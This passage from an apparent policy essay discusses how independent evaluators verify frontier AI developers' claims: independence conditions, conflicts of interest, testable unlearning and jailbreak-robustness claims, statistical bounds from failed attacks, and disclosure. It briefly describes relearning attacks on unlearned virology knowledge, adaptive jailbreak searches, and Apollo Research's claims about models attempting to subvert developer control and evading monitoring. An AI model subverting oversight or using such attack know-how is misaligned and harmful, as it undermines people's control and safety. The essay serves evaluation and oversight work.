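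A regulator can make up for some of these weaknesses by appointing outside experts, as the European Commission has the power to do. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, recommends an international audit standard, ISAE 3000, which separates five roles: the party responsible for the thing being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the audit, the auditor, and the people who rely on the result. In most voluntary evaluations, the developer fills the first three. If a regulator commissions the test instead, the same evaluator can do the same work without depending on the developer to invite it back.

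Someone also has to pay for verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies choose their own evaluators and proposes a body to accredit and fund the evaluators. A plan in Tech Policy Press, modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, would have the industry pay into a common fund. With such a fund, an evaluator would not lose a client by publishing a bad result. Evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole, so a regulator should set the contributions and assign the work.

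### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, after several companies had promised to embed evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

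- Evaluators control their own reports. No frontier AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and protects only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
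- Companies do not retaliate against reasonable methods or unflattering findings, and evaluators keep their funding when they publish such findings.
- Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one on one.

OpenAI's November pilots do not meet the last condition, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The condition also leaves a gap for unlearning claims, because it ties an evaluator's access to what the company's own risk assessors have. A company whose staff never run relearning tests could argue that it doesn't have to give evaluators the tools to run them. Evaluators should therefore ask explicitly for the ability to fine-tune the model.

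The exception for intellectual property could be just as troublesome. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and a developer could defend many of them as protecting critical commercial secrets. The letter limits how long the redaction process can take, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but it does not require the company to ever release the withheld evidence.

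The letter presents AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Evaluators complete a checklist about their access, funding and conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were early adopters.

### Ties between evaluators and AI companies

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if organisations with similar ties evaluated oil companies. He also uses METR's own conflict-of-interest test against the group, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

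People involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. His response, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), identifies several loopholes in the 19-page standard. Evaluators have to state whether their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or are about to. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the team could still truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about past interests too, and *PNAS*, for example, covers the previous 48 months.

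AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Members with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

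OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal supports Goodfire's claim to independence, but the company may still find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

Defenders of evaluators reply that expertise is rare, and that financial regulators also hire people from the firms they supervise. On this view, critics should point to bad decisions instead of associations. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a result, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have chosen. METR also disclosed the job talks itself, although its checklist did not require it. But such influence would be hard to see from outside, because it could lead evaluators to leave a question unasked. Most of the loopholes would be easy to close. Asking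 about the past four years and pending job offers would not exclude any scarce expert, though some might have to withdraw from a particular test. Apollo Research already removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation concerned.

A verifier's conflicts of interest matter more when it passes a model than when it fails one. If a verifier restores a model's virology knowledge, a second team can confirm the result by repeating the attack, whoever employs the first team. But readers have to trust that a verifier tried hard when it reports that no attack worked. A friendly evaluator can produce a pass without falsifying anything, simply by choosing a few weak fine-tuning runs. Regulators should therefore apply the strictest independence rules to teams whose passes they intend to rely on, and have a second team repeat the most important tests.

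### Making a claim testable

Even an ideal verifier can do little with a vague claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence instead. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach but writes in a personal capacity. She is probably right about loss of control, since there is no settled way to measure it. An unlearning claim is easier to make precise, because the developer can name a subject, an exam and an amount of fine-tuning.

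Apollo Research has proposed building embedded evaluations around claims that the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
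- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

These claims are much better than a general statement that a model is safe, but they still need more detail. The second depends on what counts as a strong test. A single recorded attempt would refute the third, but confirming it would require complete records of everything the model did.

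The table shows how a developer could make two common claims precise. All the figures are invented.

| | Unlearning claim | Robustness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | "We removed dangerous virology knowledge" | "Our safeguards resist jailbreaks" |
| Exact version | The released weights, identified by a fingerprint | The weights, filters, thresholds and system prompt in use on 1 March |
| Ability or safeguard | Answering a private virology exam | Refusing 50 listed types of request about weapons |
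| Attacker's resources | 20 million tokens of training text and $50,000 of computing per attempt | Ten skilled people with ordinary accounts, working for four weeks |
| Threshold | Below 40 per cent, where guessing gives 25 | No single prompt that works for more than five of the 50 types |
| What would falsify it | One fine-tuned version that scores clearly above 40 per cent and still works normally | One such prompt that works again when a second tester tries it |

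The verifier and the developer should agree on these details before testing starts. Otherwise, a developer can see the results and then say its claim assumed a weaker attacker. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise tells evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they leave out. The network is a group of government bodies from ten members, including the EU, Britain and the US. Its guidance covers automated tests of ability but excludes attacks on safeguards, so a verifier can't rely on it alone to test a robustness claim.

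A developer that writes its own claim can choose a weak attacker. The verifier should test the claim as written, then strengthen the attack until the safeguard breaks or time runs out, and report both results. A claim that unlearning withstands 20 million tokens of further training may be true but of little use if 25 million would restore the knowledge.

Even a precise claim rests on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulation to make developers state and defend them. For the virology claim, the main assumptions are that the exam measures knowledge that would help an attacker, that the testers found the best training material, and that nobody has a very different way to misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions, and they think many cannot currently be justified well. Applied strictly,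 that rule could stop most frontier development. A regulator could apply a milder version to unlearning by requiring other safeguards wherever the assumptions are weak.

### How much assurance does a check give?

Outside checks of the same claim can differ greatly in depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes checks that confirm a developer's own work from checks in which assessors choose their own methods. An outsider who only repeated the virology developer's exam could confirm the score exactly and still miss suppressed knowledge.

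*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can compare the depth of audits. The levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Eight weeks of fine-tuning on machines the developer controls would be much closer to the bottom of this scale than the top, however good the attacks were, because the testers would be trusting the developer to supply the right model and not read their questions. Fingerprints, random checks of servers and secure enclaves would reduce the need for that trust.

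Auditors who follow ISAE 3000 word their conclusions according to how much evidence they have. With enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", they state that a claim is correct in all important respects. For "limited assurance", they state only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong. A relearning test that fails to restore the unlearned knowledge supports only the limited-assurance wording, because a better attack might restore it.

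### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a verifier tries to jailbreak a product 300 times and fails every time. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

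The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the verifier can report that the success rate is "below about 1 per cent". Thirty failed attempts would support only "below about 10 per cent", and 3,000 would support "below about 0.1 per cent".

An attack success rate just under 1 per cent is not very reassuring if attackers can keep trying, because at 1 per cent an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 70 attempts. The bound also holds only if the verifier recognises every success. If the software that marks the answers misses half the successes, the bound doubles to 2 per cent.

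The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, which is hard to achieve. A tester might write 30 prompts and reword each one ten times. If all ten versions of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent.

More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test. For a method that nobody tried, n is zero and the formula gives no limit. Attackers who adapt make this worse, because they use each refusal to choose the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues found that some defences stopped about 99 per cent of attacks from a standard list but almost none from an automated search. A verifier who used only the list would have correctly calculated a low success rate, but that rate would not have applied to an attacker who ran the search.

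The formula is even less useful for relearning tests. If 20 fine-tuning recipes all fail, a verifier could calculate that fewer than about 14 per cent of similar recipes would work. But an attacker needs only one good recipe and can reuse it. The verifier should report its best result and how hard it searched, instead of an average success rate.

A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it refutes a claim that no attack works without any need for statistics. It may not refute a claim about a rate, however. One success in 300 independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on the success rate, which is compatible with a claim of "below 2 per cent".

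### A sample verdict

The following verdict concerns the invented unlearning claim in the table above. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented too.

| Item | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claim | After fine-tuning on up to 20 million tokens, with up to $50,000 of computing per attempt, Model V 3.2 scores below 40 per cent on a four-choice virology exam. |
| Model | We recorded the fingerprint of the weights before testing and found the same fingerprint on ten customer servers that we picked at random. |
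| Access given | Eight weeks of free fine-tuning on the developer's servers, including direct changes to the weights, with all filters off. |
| Access refused | The version from before unlearning, and the documents the developer used for unlearning. |
| Tests | 240 fine-tuning runs with 12 kinds of training text, some after rescaling the weights. We used 600 exam questions that the developer had not seen. |
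| Result | The best run scored 34 per cent, with a margin of error of 4 points. The model kept its general ability. |
| Conclusion | Our tests did not refute the claim. They do not prove that the knowledge is gone, and the documents we did not receive might have made our attacks stronger. We could not check the developer's statement that the earlier version scored 70 per cent. |
| Redactions | We withheld our training texts and settings because they could help an attacker. The developer removed the model's size, which does not affect our conclusion. |
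| Funding and ties | The regulator paid us. Nobody on the team has worked for an AI developer in the past four years or is discussing a job with one. |
| Validity | This verdict lapses after six months. It lapses sooner if the developer changes the weights in any way, including by compressing them, or if anyone publishes a stronger relearning attack. |

The developer's refusal to hand over documents weakens this verdict because the result was a pass. If the best run had scored 55 per cent, the claim would have been false and the refusal would hardly have mattered, since more access could only have made the attacks stronger. A developer that expects to pass therefore has a good reason to grant full access. A regulator can strengthen that incentive by not counting a pass as evidence of safety when the developer withheld something important.

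When a verdict expires depends on what the test covered. The UK AI Security Institute lists events that may call for new tests after release, including major updates, new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field and newly discovered ways around safeguards. A new web search tool might make the model more dangerous, but it would not void the virology verdict, which is about the weights. A verdict on a whole product would expire much more often, because even a change to a filter's threshold could alter the result.

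### False reassurance

A newspaper could accurately report that independent experts had tested Model V for eight weeks with access to its weights, but readers would learn almost nothing about the model's knowledge of virology. The title of the Brookings Institution article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up the problem. Access only lets a verifier gather evidence, and a team with generous access can still choose the wrong training text or run out of time before trying the right one.

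Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as scientists do with any experiment. In the sample verdict, the verifier measured exam scores after 240 attempts at relearning. Those scores support a claim about one model and attacks of limited size, but not a claim that the model is safe, or even that it could not help someone make a virus, since a user could paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

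Developers benefit when a verdict is taken to cover more than was tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company facing a lawsuit might cite a narrow pass as proof that it had been careful. Regulators could forbid developers from advertising a verdict without stating its limits, much as they restrict food companies' health claims.

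### What should the public learn?

Some details of a relearning test should stay secret. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* describes a policy of "selective disclosure". Under this policy, evaluators state the purpose and method of a test clearly but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. Withholding them protects the public and keeps the test questions usable.

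Cotra would publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. She argues that this lets scientists judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She accepts that this has limits, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face breach described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

For an unlearning claim, a useful rule would be to publish what readers need to interpret the result and withhold what attackers need to reproduce it. The claim, the scores, the amount of fine-tuning and a list of any access that was refused should be public, but the training text and exact settings should not. The cost of a successful attack is the hardest case, because readers need it to judge how serious the failure is, but attackers can also learn from it that the attack is affordable. Publishing a rough figure,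 such as "under $1,000", is probably the best compromise.

When a verifier has to withhold evidence that its conclusion depends on, it should at least tell readers that the evidence exists and who else has seen it. A second team with the necessary clearance could examine the evidence and publish a short statement on whether it agrees with the conclusion. The public still could not check the result, but would not have to rely on one team's judgement.

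Readers also need to know about tests that never produced a report. If developers can stop evaluators from publishing, the public may see three passes and never hear of two failures. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they start. A public register of verification tests, listing the model, the claim and the planned completion date, would show when a verdict was missing without revealing anything about the weights.

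Publishing a finding does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, examined 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate change in response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluators, so the true share of ignored findings is probably lower. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

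A regulator could require the developer to publish a reply within a fixed period after a failed test, such as 30 days. The developer would have to state what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and the verifier would then repeat the attack on any new version.
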